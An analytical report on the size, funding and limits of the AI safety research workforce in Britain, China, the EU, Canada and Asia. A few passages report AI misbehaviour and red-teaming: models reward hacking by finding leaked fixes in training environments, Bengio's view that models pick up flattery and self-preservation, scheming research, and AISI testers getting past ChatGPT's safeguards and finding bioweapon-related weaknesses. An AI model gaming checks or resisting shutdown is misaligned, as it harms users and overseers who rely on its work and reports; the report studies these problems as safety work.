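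Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, twice the number McAleese counted in 2025. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The Star reports total government backing of £360 million, which would last more than five years at the current rate. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI's annual budget is nearly nine times that, and not far below the roughly $100 million a year that Coefficient was giving to the whole field.

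AISI cannot match company salaries. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages elsewhere. It still hired people from DeepMind and other leading developers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says these hires helped AISI gain the companies' trust. The government's contribution to the field in London thus depended partly on DeepMind's, because the institute would have had fewer experienced people to recruit locally in a city without a major AI company.

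That trust has given AISI unusual access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind have agreed to let it test models before release. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But the companies do not tell its researchers how they train their top models.

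AISI's access to the companies' models is also voluntary (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The companies restored access after 17 days, and on 12 October the Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models again (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A researcher who moves to London for early access to models therefore depends partly on decisions made in Washington and San Francisco.

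Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI and the Bletchley summit for a wider cluster of organisations that includes the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and the company Faculty AI. That overstates the government's role, since all three are older than the institute. AISI has probably helped such groups grow and stay in Britain, but London would have had a sizeable safety community without it.

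### New money and the worry about dependence

In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same month, the American chipmaker Nvidia pledged $50 million of computing a year for five years, provided through data centres in Britain. The computing is for research on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. The recipients named in The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) are the BOLD lab led by Oxford, the SOFAIR project led by University College London, and Imperial College London.

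The pledge should help with the shortage of computing power that pushed researchers out of universities, though it does not include access to unreleased models. It also consists of computing time, so universities cannot use it to pay salaries.

Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reports that Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, is concerned that researchers who work mainly with one supplier's tools may produce tests that reflect those tools. Nvidia could then influence what counts as a safe agent. Bandyopadhyay wants AISI and its parent department to insist on open publication and to tie the work to national plans for testing AI.

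The hardware alone probably changes little, because Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, already runs on Nvidia chips. The risk would be greater if the researchers also adopted Nvidia's software for building and testing agents, because Nvidia would then supply part of what they are meant to judge.

The dependence is clearer at the new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that the government announced on 24 October. It has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) shows that the companies' share is largely credits for using their models, along with computing and technical help. Up to two-thirds of the lab's backing is therefore support in kind from two American companies, which the lab could not easily transfer to another supplier. On the day of the announcement, the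 AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain should not rely entirely on technology built overseas.

The lab will also add fewer AI safety researchers than its budget suggests. Its first task is to use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. That could reduce the harm from a biological attack planned with AI, but much of the work is biology rather than research on AI models.

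### Speed, influence and insularity

Working close together lets researchers get feedback faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in this field. Researchers who share an office can get comments the same day.

Good relations with developers can also make models safer. AISI's testers got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star. They report such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. AISI did this from London, thousands of miles from OpenAI's headquarters. Formal agreements and trusted staff seem to matter more for this kind of influence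 than a nearby office.

Researchers inside a company are closer still, but less free to publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

Critics argue that the closeness has made the field insular. The publication Transformer describes researchers and funders who live, work and socialise together, which can let a few ideas dominate. One example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model step by step. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, called the surge "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle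 language, complained that newcomers ignored its conferences and rediscovered its methods.

A 2025 paper raised a similar concern about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. It warned that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected such behaviour might read too much into their results, as researchers who tried to teach language to apes did in the 1970s.

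Much of this evidence is testimony, and some of it suggests the opposite. Hendrycks works in San Francisco and openly disagrees with fashionable ideas in the field, and Google DeepMind scaled back some of its own mechanistic interpretability work in late 2025. Geography is also not the only cause of the field's insularity. Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, an online forum that anyone can read. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits only people whom existing members trust, and working in alignment research does not guarantee membership. Some of the insularity would probably remain even if researchers lived farther apart.

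The main reply to the critics is that safety research is spreading through ordinary computer science departments. Most academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject until recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and sees no shortage of students. The spread should bring in more outside reviewers and people with different training.

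The growth of university research may not bring in many different ideas, however. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics had taken up mechanistic interpretability partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. Those academics' departments were adopting the existing community's priorities. The growth may not spread the work out much geographically either, since the three British universities that Nvidia named are all in London or about an hour away by train.

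## How large is the safety community in China, and what limits it?

China probably has between 100 and 300 people doing technical research on the safety of advanced AI, most of them at universities and state-backed laboratories. Nobody seems to have published a proper count, so this range is a rough estimate based on the number of research groups and a guess about company staff. Their output has grown from about 15 papers a month in early 2024 to 57 in April 2026. The main limits are scarce private money, few full-time jobs outside established institutions, and pressure inside companies to put a model's capabilities first.

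### Papers and research groups

Most of the figures come from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation whose list of 28 research groups greatly changed the estimate of China's share of technical staff. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast interview with two of its leaders, calls it independent. Brian Tse is the chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng oversees the international work. In October 2026 that work included a briefing for staff at OpenAI's headquarters (Maxwell, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, 2026). Concordia AI also tests models and holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, so it belongs to the community it counts and has some interest in showing that the community is substantial.

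Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) identified 11 key research groups and counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, averaged over the previous six months. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the new edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

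These counts cover a much narrower field than ETO's, which average about 94 Chinese articles a month for 2019 to 2024. Concordia AI counts only work on the risks of frontier models. For its 2024 edition, it chose as key groups those that had written a substantial portion of the papers, so a team that tests models privately for a company or a ministry could do a lot of safety work without appearing on the list. The number of groups also depends on Concordia AI's threshold for inclusion, and a change in that threshold between editions could explain part of the rise from 11 to 28.

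The paper counts are not exactly comparable either, because the 2024 figure is a six-month average, covering about 90 papers, and the later figures are for single months. Single months vary more, partly because researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines. June 2025 may have been unusually busy because it came just after the deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Monthly counts also vary by chance. If papers came out independently of one another, a month in which 57 were expected could easily have 50 or 65.

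Allowing only for chance, output in April 2026 was between 2.7 and 5.3 times the 2024 average, so it clearly grew over the two years. The growth since June 2025 is much less certain. The count had risen 58% by April 2026, but the underlying rate could have risen by anywhere from 4% to 140%.

Taken at face value, the increase since early 2024 is about 85% a year. ETO's broader count of Chinese articles grew by about 36% a year between 2019 and 2024. Frontier safety is probably growing faster in China than the wider field, although the two periods barely overlap.

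Paper counts are a poor guide to how many people work on safety full-time. A doctoral student who writes one paper on jailbreaks and spends the rest of the year on image recognition adds as much to the count as a full-time safety researcher who publishes once a year. Researchers may also be writing papers faster than they did in 2024, in which case the number of researchers has grown more slowly than the number of papers.

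### Strong and weak topics

In 2024, Concordia AI found that Chinese groups were strong in robustness but did only limited work on interpretability. Their newer subjects included unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model, such as how to produce a toxin), the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether language models seek power or show self-awareness.

The range of topics has widened since then. The newsletter's *AI Safety in China #23* covered papers on safer protein models and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves. A 2026 issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, included Chinese work on agent security and mechanistic interpretability, which has also been popular in San Francisco. Because the newsletter selects notable papers, it shows that people in China work on a topic but not how many do.

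According to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on an index of AI papers, AI research in mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. If the same is true of safety research, Chinese groups are likely to produce a lot of work on agents and much less on problems that few people elsewhere study.

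Loss of control may be one of the weaker areas of safety research in China. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it thought this was unlikely to happen in the near term. The judgement about timing is defensible, but the low ranking could make it harder for researchers who work on the problem to get state funding.

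### The main institutions

Shanghai AI Lab contributed to one in ten of the papers, the largest known share, which would be about six of those published in April 2026. It also builds its own models, so its safety researchers do not depend on a company for access to models. In 2025 it worked with Concordia AI on a plan for managing frontier risks and published results from its own risk tests, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described as building on the best international practice.

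According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a new safety group at the country's main cybersecurity standards committee, with vice-chairs from bodies that include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou called for it to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The head of a university department in Britain or the United States would rarely have such a direct part in writing national standards.

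The 20 university groups make up most of Concordia AI's list. The best known abroad is probably Yaodong Yang's alignment group at Peking University. Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, has technical researchers and AI governance specialists. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a newer body whose stated main purpose is safety. The institute, Tsinghua and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) have all worked on the safety of AI agents.

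ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes testing by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, issues certificates and publicises the results. The tests cover five categories, including the safety of models that write code. AI safety institutes elsewhere do this kind of work too, but companies choose whether to enter.

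China's official counterpart to those institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the association describes itself as their counterpart and that little had been published about it. Its Chinese name translates as "research network", which describes it better because its members are existing institutions such as Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. Adding the association to a staff count could therefore count the same people twice. It is unclear whether it has its own staff or budget, as Britain's AISI does.

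Much of the association's visible activity has been bringing people together. It hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. At the same conference, Chinese developers renewed a set of safety commitments under the association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks than before. DeepSeek did not take part in this second round. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the earlier international commitments agreed in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

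### Safety staff at Chinese companies

CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that 5 to 10 people work on alignment and harm reduction at each of the main Chinese AI companies. This is the only recent estimate of company staff. It appeared on 14 November 2026 in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong asking for research partners and donations.

The post does not name the companies, but one reasonable list is the nine leading developers, from Alibaba to StepFun, in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For those nine, the estimate implies 45 to 90 people in total.

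The estimate is weak evidence. It is half a sentence in brackets, beginning with "afaik" ("as far as I know"). The post gives no method and does not define harm reduction, which could cover anything from research on deceptive models to filtering users' requests. Its writers run a training community for AI safety in China and want money for a project that depends on the companies having too few safety staff. But they are better placed than most people to know, since company employees often take their courses and they have talked to staff about how the work is organised.

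The companies' limited disclosures suggest that the range is plausible but may be somewhat low. Z.AI's Safety Center alone has more staff than the top of the range, and Alibaba splits its safety staff between two teams, so counting only one would give too low a figure.

Some Chinese developers are also small, which makes a safety staff of 5 to 10 less surprising. Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) put total staff at about 300 for Moonshot, over 400 for MiniMax and over 1,000 for Z.AI. At Moonshot, 5 to 10 safety staff would be 1.7% to 3.3% of the workforce, not far below the 3.4% that Olson found across four Western developers. At Z.AI, the same number would be 1% at most. The Western companies still have far more safety staff in absolute terms, even on McAleese's strict count.

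ByteDance may soon exceed the range. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's research unit, Seed, announced an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The team's work will include safety training at different stages of a model's development, automated searches for weaknesses, tools for monitoring and explaining a model's behaviour, and preparation for new risks. Seed also promised independent testing and cooperation with universities.

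The most significant promise is computing power comparable to what frontier model teams receive. Safety researchers need it to train and test models at a realistic scale. The state-backed newspaper The Paper called Seed the first Chinese frontier developer with a standalone department for safety and alignment. That may be true of alignment, but other companies already had staff assigned to safety, as Z.AI's Safety Center shows.

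ByteDance also has an AI data and safety department, which is easy to confuse with the Seed team. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the company created it in August 2026 from a data team that dates from 2023, under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. Its staff find, clean and generate training data and check its quality. Some of this work affects how safely a model behaves, but counting the whole department as AI safety staff would badly inflate the total.

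### A rough headcount

The table combines the figures for research groups and companies. Because the size of a typical group is unknown, it assumes two, five or eight full-time equivalents per group, the same assumptions that gave the range for China's share in the worldwide count.

| Average staff per group | Staff in 28 groups | With 45 company staff | With 90 company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 56 | 101 | 146 |
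| Five | 140 | 185 | 230 |
| Eight | 224 | 269 | 314 |

The totals may count some company staff twice, since eight of the 28 groups are outside universities and a few of those may belong to developers. They also leave out small groups that publish too little to make the list, and people who work only on governance.

Assuming five people per group, adding the company staff would raise China's share of the world's technical safety researchers from 15% to between 18% and 22%. This uses the version of the count that also adds missing American and British university groups. The United States and Britain would together have 72% to 75%, so most of the workforce would be in those two countries even with a fairly generous estimate for Chinese companies.

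### Private money and the rules on foreign grants

China has no equivalent of the donors who paid for independent safety organisations in the United States and Britain. Nick Corvino, who wrote about the problem in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026, said independent safety researchers there have "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. No published figure shows how much they receive, so the claim rests on his informed judgment.

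Chinese donors give a lot to charity. Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data estimated that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in money and goods in 2023, of which 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) went to scientific research. Coefficient Giving spends about $100 million a year on advanced AI, which is only 5% of the amount donated to research in China. Chinese donors could therefore afford to fund a safety field like the West's, but few seem to have chosen to.

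One possible reason is that most donations come from companies, which gave 77% of the money and goods, while individuals gave 22%. Early funding for AI safety in the West came largely from a few rich people who were willing to support an obscure cause, whereas a company may prefer a cause that customers and officials already recognise. Organised philanthropy in China is also fairly new. Corvino dates its expansion to after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and the Charity Law that regulates it was passed only in 2016.

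Foreign donors could in principle fill the gap, but China's Overseas NGO Law makes small grants difficult. Suppose a foundation in San Francisco wants to support three researchers in Beijing who have left their university to study deceptive behaviour in language models. The foundation may not run or finance activities in China unless it registers a representative office there or finds a Chinese partner organisation to file the project as a temporary activity. Registering an office is a lot of work for one grant. If the foundation uses a partner, the money must go through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately.

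The three researchers are unlikely to have a suitable partner unless they return to an institution like the one they left. A university already has a bank account, an accounts office and officials who know the procedure. The law therefore allows foreign funding but makes it much easier to receive at established institutions, where most Chinese safety researchers already work.

An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, claimed that only one group in China did technical alignment research, and that its founder paid for everything personally after failing to secure funding through Western non-profits. Commenters criticised the post for its thin evidence, and the claim that there is only one group is certainly out of date. The founder's funding problem is still believable, because the rules on foreign money have not obviously eased.

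Domestic charities also face some political uncertainty. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law states that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. This does not prohibit research on AI risk, which Chinese leaders discuss openly. But an independent group would have reason to be careful about criticising a state-backed laboratory or a national champion, and so would its donors.

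### Few jobs, and pressure to work on capabilities

The shortage of money limits career options. A Chinese student who takes a course on AI safety can join a university group, apply to a state-backed institute or compete for one of the few posts at a company. Few established full-time jobs exist elsewhere. Corvino also mentions businesses that sell safety services, but these depend on paying customers, which favours work that helps a client launch a product over research with no immediate buyer.

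Training is no longer the obvious bottleneck. CMLKevin and Sun describe their community as one of the largest for AI safety in China, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast about a two-week visit in July 2026, mentions the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing. The next step after training seems to be missing. Without something like the stipends and extensions that MATS offers, a promising student in Beijing may have to choose between a doctorate, ordinary AI work and moving abroad.

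Safety groups also have to compete with ordinary AI jobs for staff. According to data from the recruitment platform Boss Zhipin, reported by Caixin Global, new AI-related job postings grew by 74% in 2025, after growing by 36.5% the year before. Salaries for the most sought-after people exceeded a million yuan, or about $140,000. Even a well-funded safety group would find it hard to compete, and an independent one could hardly compete at all.

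People who already work at a developer face a different pressure. CMLKevin and Sun report hearing from employees that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that companies widely see slowing development as too costly. This is second-hand testimony from unnamed staff, but it is consistent with the small size of the safety teams. Similar pressure exists at American companies, but they have more staff and money to cope with it.

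CMLKevin and Sun want to work on reward hacking, a problem that shows why the shortage of staff matters. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks in a simulated environment and gets a reward when it passes an automatic check. In a badly built environment, the model can get the reward without doing the task. For example, it might have to fix a bug in a program whose version history already contains the fix. The model can then learn to look for the answer instead of fixing the bug. If this happens often enough, it may learn to exploit weak checks in general, including in real work after release.

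According to the post, two-thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its MiMo v2.6 model and then published had leaks of this kind. Chinese developers buy many environments from domestic suppliers, and these need inspection. Inspecting them is tedious and doesn't produce an impressive new model, so it is easy to neglect. CMLKevin and Sun propose placing their own staff inside the companies to find and repair faulty environments, and publishing regular reports on the failures they see.

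The plan avoids some of the usual obstacles because auditors who improve a developer's training data also improve its product, which gives the developer a commercial reason to let them in. This could also limit what the auditors work on, since a developer might be much less interested in paying for research that shows its best model is unsafe.

### Does a count of safety jobs miss how China does safety?

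Some observers think these comparisons measure China by the wrong standard. They say universities and the state do most of the country's safety work, and that few of the jobs are at dedicated non-profits. If so, the lack of a Chinese METR or Redwood Research reflects different institutions more than a lack of concern. The Cognitive Revolution's host returned from China with a similarly sympathetic view and spent much of a two-and-a-half-hour episode arguing against the belief that China does not care about AI safety.

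Part of this argument is well supported. The index that Caixin reported on showed that universities and public research institutes are the main contributors to Chinese AI research, while company researchers in the United States work across more of the field. Safety research in China follows the same pattern, with 20 of the 28 key groups at universities. A count based mainly on organisations with "AI safety" on their websites will include fewer people in China for that reason alone.

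Such a count also misses company employees who reduce risks as part of another job. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter discussed DeepSeek's methods for limiting reward hacking in agents, although DeepSeek is not known for a large safety team. The engineers responsible may well work in the group that trains the models. But McAleese's strict count also leaves out such employees at Western companies.

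The argument is strongest for state testers, because McAleese included 50 people at Britain's AISI. CAICT staff who test whether models help with cyberattacks should therefore count too. Their number is not public. If CAICT and similar bodies had 50 such people between them, China's share of technical staff would rise from 18–22% to about 22–25%. The United States and Britain would still have more than two-thirds of the total.

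Counting everything that Chinese institutions call safety would overstate the size of the safety community. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which is why ChinAI's translation of CAICT's work uses "safety/security" throughout. It can cover data protection, network security and control over what a chatbot says about politics. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the campaign group Human Rights in China, cites research showing that political requirements are increasingly embedded in the country's technical standards for generative AI. An engineer who stops a model from discussing a banned subject may work in a safety department, but that work does not protect anyone from accidents, misuse or loss of control.

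Many jobs in China will combine AI safety with political censorship. The same team might use one filter to block both instructions for making a nerve agent and criticism of the Communist Party. Only blocking the nerve agent instructions is AI safety in the sense used for the other countries, and job titles do not show how a team divides its time. A fair count would require asking Chinese institutions what their staff work on.

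## Where else is safety work growing?

The largest safety teams outside the United States, Britain and China are in Brussels and Montreal, with roughly 40 people each. Singapore, Australia, Japan and South Korea have small national institutes that do some work of their own, while India's still exists mainly on paper. There are no good figures on how many researchers trained in these places stay there, though Canada now has an employer large enough to keep some of its own.

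### The European Union

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McAleese's 2025 list counted 50 full-time equivalents in the whole office and classed them all as non-technical, so it may have missed a sizeable technical team.

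The European Commission's technical staff develop and run tests of general-purpose models, much as AISI's do, but the Commission has legal powers that AISI lacks. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers and, where necessary, access to their models. It can also order changes and impose fines.

The office may not have enough people to use these powers well. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 staff between them, and that policymakers and AI experts have questioned whether the office can cope. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's staff at just over 125, with plans to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. The later figure of about 140 suggests that it had not yet met that target. The office has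 still attracted some well-known researchers, including the safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford University and RAND.

The European Commission expects to offer about 40 more posts across the two units in 2027, if the budget allows. Only some will go to safety researchers, because its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) also invites lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to apply. Applicants must be EU citizens, so an Irish researcher at AISI in London could apply but a British colleague could not. Applicants must also know two EU languages and pass a general test for contract staff. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

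Europe's independent groups are smaller. McAleese's list includes six on the continent, with 42 FTEs in total, about as many people as the AI Office's safety unit has. France has SaferAI (14 FTEs), which works on how companies should manage AI risks, and CeSIA (5), which does mostly policy and advocacy. Prague has GoodAI (5) and the Alignment of Complex Systems group (5), which draws on several disciplines to study how AI systems and people interact. Switzerland has the Simon Institute in Geneva (10), which works on international governance, and Lakera (3), a company that protects AI products from attacks.

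Germany has no organisation on the list, though it produces many safety papers. Its safety researchers probably work in ordinary university departments and engineering companies, where few people would describe themselves as AI safety researchers. CEPA reports that Germany has also set up a national institute since 2024.

### Canada

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, had roughly 40 staff in July 2026. McAleese had put it at 10 FTEs ten months earlier. LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, expects it to have 100 staff within a year and eventually well over 300. At 100, it would be about as large as AISI's current technical staff, though LawZero's total also includes managers and support staff.

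LawZero works on a single project, Scientist AI. Most language models learn by imitating human writing, and Bengio thinks they can pick up human habits such as flattery and self-preservation from it. Scientist AI learns from statements marked as true or false, and its designers want it to explain and predict without goals of its own. LawZero has not yet decided what it will eventually sell, but its first product would probably be a guardrail attached to another company's model. Before an AI agent deleted files, for example, the guardrail could estimate how likely the deletion was to cause harm and block it if the risk was too high.

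In September 2026 Canada and Germany agreed to give up to C$300 million to expand LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research lab (LawZero, 2026). Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing in Canada with two local data centre companies. The full amount would be about $215 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving gave to all work on advanced AI from January 2024 to late 2025. LawZero started with a reported $30 million from donors, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

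The Canadian AI Safety Institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with its American counterpart, but much of its research happens outside the institute. The industry ministry leads it, the National Research Council supplies technical staff, and CIFAR, a research charity, gives grants to outside experts (Canadian AI Safety Institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). The government awarded CIFAR C$27 million for this. In the first year, CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects (Davidson, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, 2026).

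The grants support fewer safety researchers than the total suggests. Ten of them were worth C$100,000 each for one year, and each could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, or 20 at most across the ten (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Some of the programme's money goes to work on bias and disinformation, which is only partly AI safety in the sense used here. Four later projects, part of a British-led programme on alignment, are closer to the core of the field and receive up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

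Ottawa promised the institute C$50 million in June 2026, along with about 70 more research chairs in AI generally (McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). It is unclear whether this is new money, since in 2024 the government had already promised it C$50 million over five years.

Mila, the Montreal AI institute where LawZero began, has by far the largest pool of potential recruits. Its *Impact Report 2024-2025* lists 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers, but they work across every branch of AI. Mila also has an AI Safety Studio, which works on protecting vulnerable users of companion chatbots.

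The teams in Brussels and Montreal are big enough to noticeably lower the American and British share of the worldwide count. Of the 604 technical FTEs on McAleese's list, 527 are American or British. Adding 40 people at the AI Office and 30 at LawZero would lower the two countries' combined share from 87% to 78%, without correcting for missing Chinese groups. This overstates the change, because British and American employers have also grown. Replacing the list's figure for AISI with AISI's own figure of 100 technical staff raises the share to 80%.

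### National institutes in Asia and Australia

National AI safety institutes range from staffed laboratories to names in policy documents, and their budgets help tell them apart. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) compares several of these budgets, and the commentary site veda.ng gives an upper limit for India's. Britain's AISI has about $88 million a year, at least ten times as much as any other institute in the table.

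| Country | Published budget | Approximate US dollars | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | $8 million a year | Testing research, international research priorities |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | $7 million a year | Research grants, joint tests, guidance |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | $5 million a year | Model tests, advice to regulators |
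| India | At most 204.6 million rupees | $2 million in total | Projects at partner institutions |
| Japan | Unclear | Unclear | Testing guides, test software, standards |
| South Korea | Unclear | Unclear | Regular tests of Korean models |

**Singapore** has the most varied community of the five countries in Asia and the Pacific. Its national institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, and several independent groups have formed around it. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes how the Singapore AI Safety Hub grew from a local meeting place into an organisation that recruits specialists from abroad. Staff there built a prototype for inference verification, a way to check that a data centre is running the model its operator claims. Neo Research, a project that started inside the hub, has audited the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.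 In July 2026 FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit, opened its first foreign office in Singapore.

*AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, by a research engineer in Tokyo, argues that Singapore succeeded by choosing a speciality early. Its government concentrated on testing and verification because it could not compete in training frontier models. The engineer admits that FAR.AI may have come for other reasons, such as Singapore's English-speaking staff and its good relations with both the United States and China.

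**Australia's** institute is newer and was still recruiting in early 2026. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that it had A$3.5 million for the financial year. If each employee cost A$200,000, including overheads, that would pay for 17 people and leave little for computing. The institute stretches its budget by working with the Gradient Institute, a research non-profit, on the risks of AI agents interacting without supervision, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment.

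The small budget is surprising because Australia has strong researchers. Australian safety articles average 51 citations in ETO's data, compared with 48 for American ones, and 19% of the Australian articles are among the most-cited tenth for their year. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney called for A$100 million a year, which would bring the institute's budget fairly close to AISI's.

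**Japan's** AI Safety Institute has staff and has produced work, mostly guidance for companies. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes guides to evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points) and free software that turns the guides into tests. About ten companies joined a task force to improve the software. Institute members also help draft international standards for checking AI systems. The institute defines safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency, so much of this work concerns ordinary business uses of AI.

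The same report lists the ability to evaluate AI in-house as one of the institute's future goals. For frontier models, the institute has turned to the Tokyo engineer's employer, a contractor that is building a test environment for the institute and the Cabinet Office. The engineer complains that Japan has no clear strategy and that the institute's staff rarely appear at international safety events. The engineer is well informed, but the contractor has an interest in how the institute spends its money. The emphasis on standards could count as a strategy, though it is unlikely to attract people who want to study frontier models.

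**South Korea** has a more regular testing programme. The government runs a competition in which Korean teams build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. The engineer quotes a member of the national institute as saying that its staff test each model for performance and safety every six months. This gives them repeated access to new models, which most small institutes lack. The country's much larger AI budget, 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) in 2026, covers AI in general, so it indicates little about the institute's size.

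**India's** institute is the clearest case of one that exists mainly on paper. The government announced it in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a central hub whose partners, such as universities and companies, would take on projects. In February 2026 the government's new AI guidelines still listed it among the institutions to be set up, according to National Herald's *Is India ready for AI?*. The 204.6 million rupees in the table is the maximum budget for a whole programme on safe and trusted AI, and is 0.2% of the national AI mission's budget. veda.ng found no permanent staff under a director and no published series of tests. Indian academics may well do good safety research through the partner projects, but they would mostly be university employees on short-term grants.

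The Philippines has no comparable institute, but independent groups there have gained some influence over legislation. Members of Safe AI Philippines advised a working group in the House of Representatives in July 2026 and proposed an institute for technical audits and standards. Most of this work is on governance, which needs far less computing power than research on models.

### Many papers in India, influential ones in Singapore

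India published almost 16 times as many safety papers in 2024 as in 2019. ETO counted 2,327 articles over the six years. If growth was steady, India published about 65 in 2019 and just over 1,000 in 2024. The articles average only 13 citations each, partly because most are too recent to have been cited much.

The age of the articles does not explain the whole gap, however, because ETO picks its top-cited articles separately for each year. A country with average results would have 10% of its articles among them, while India has 4%. The growth shows that many more Indian academics now publish on subjects such as fairness and robustness, but it is weak evidence that India has many researchers working on the risks of frontier models.

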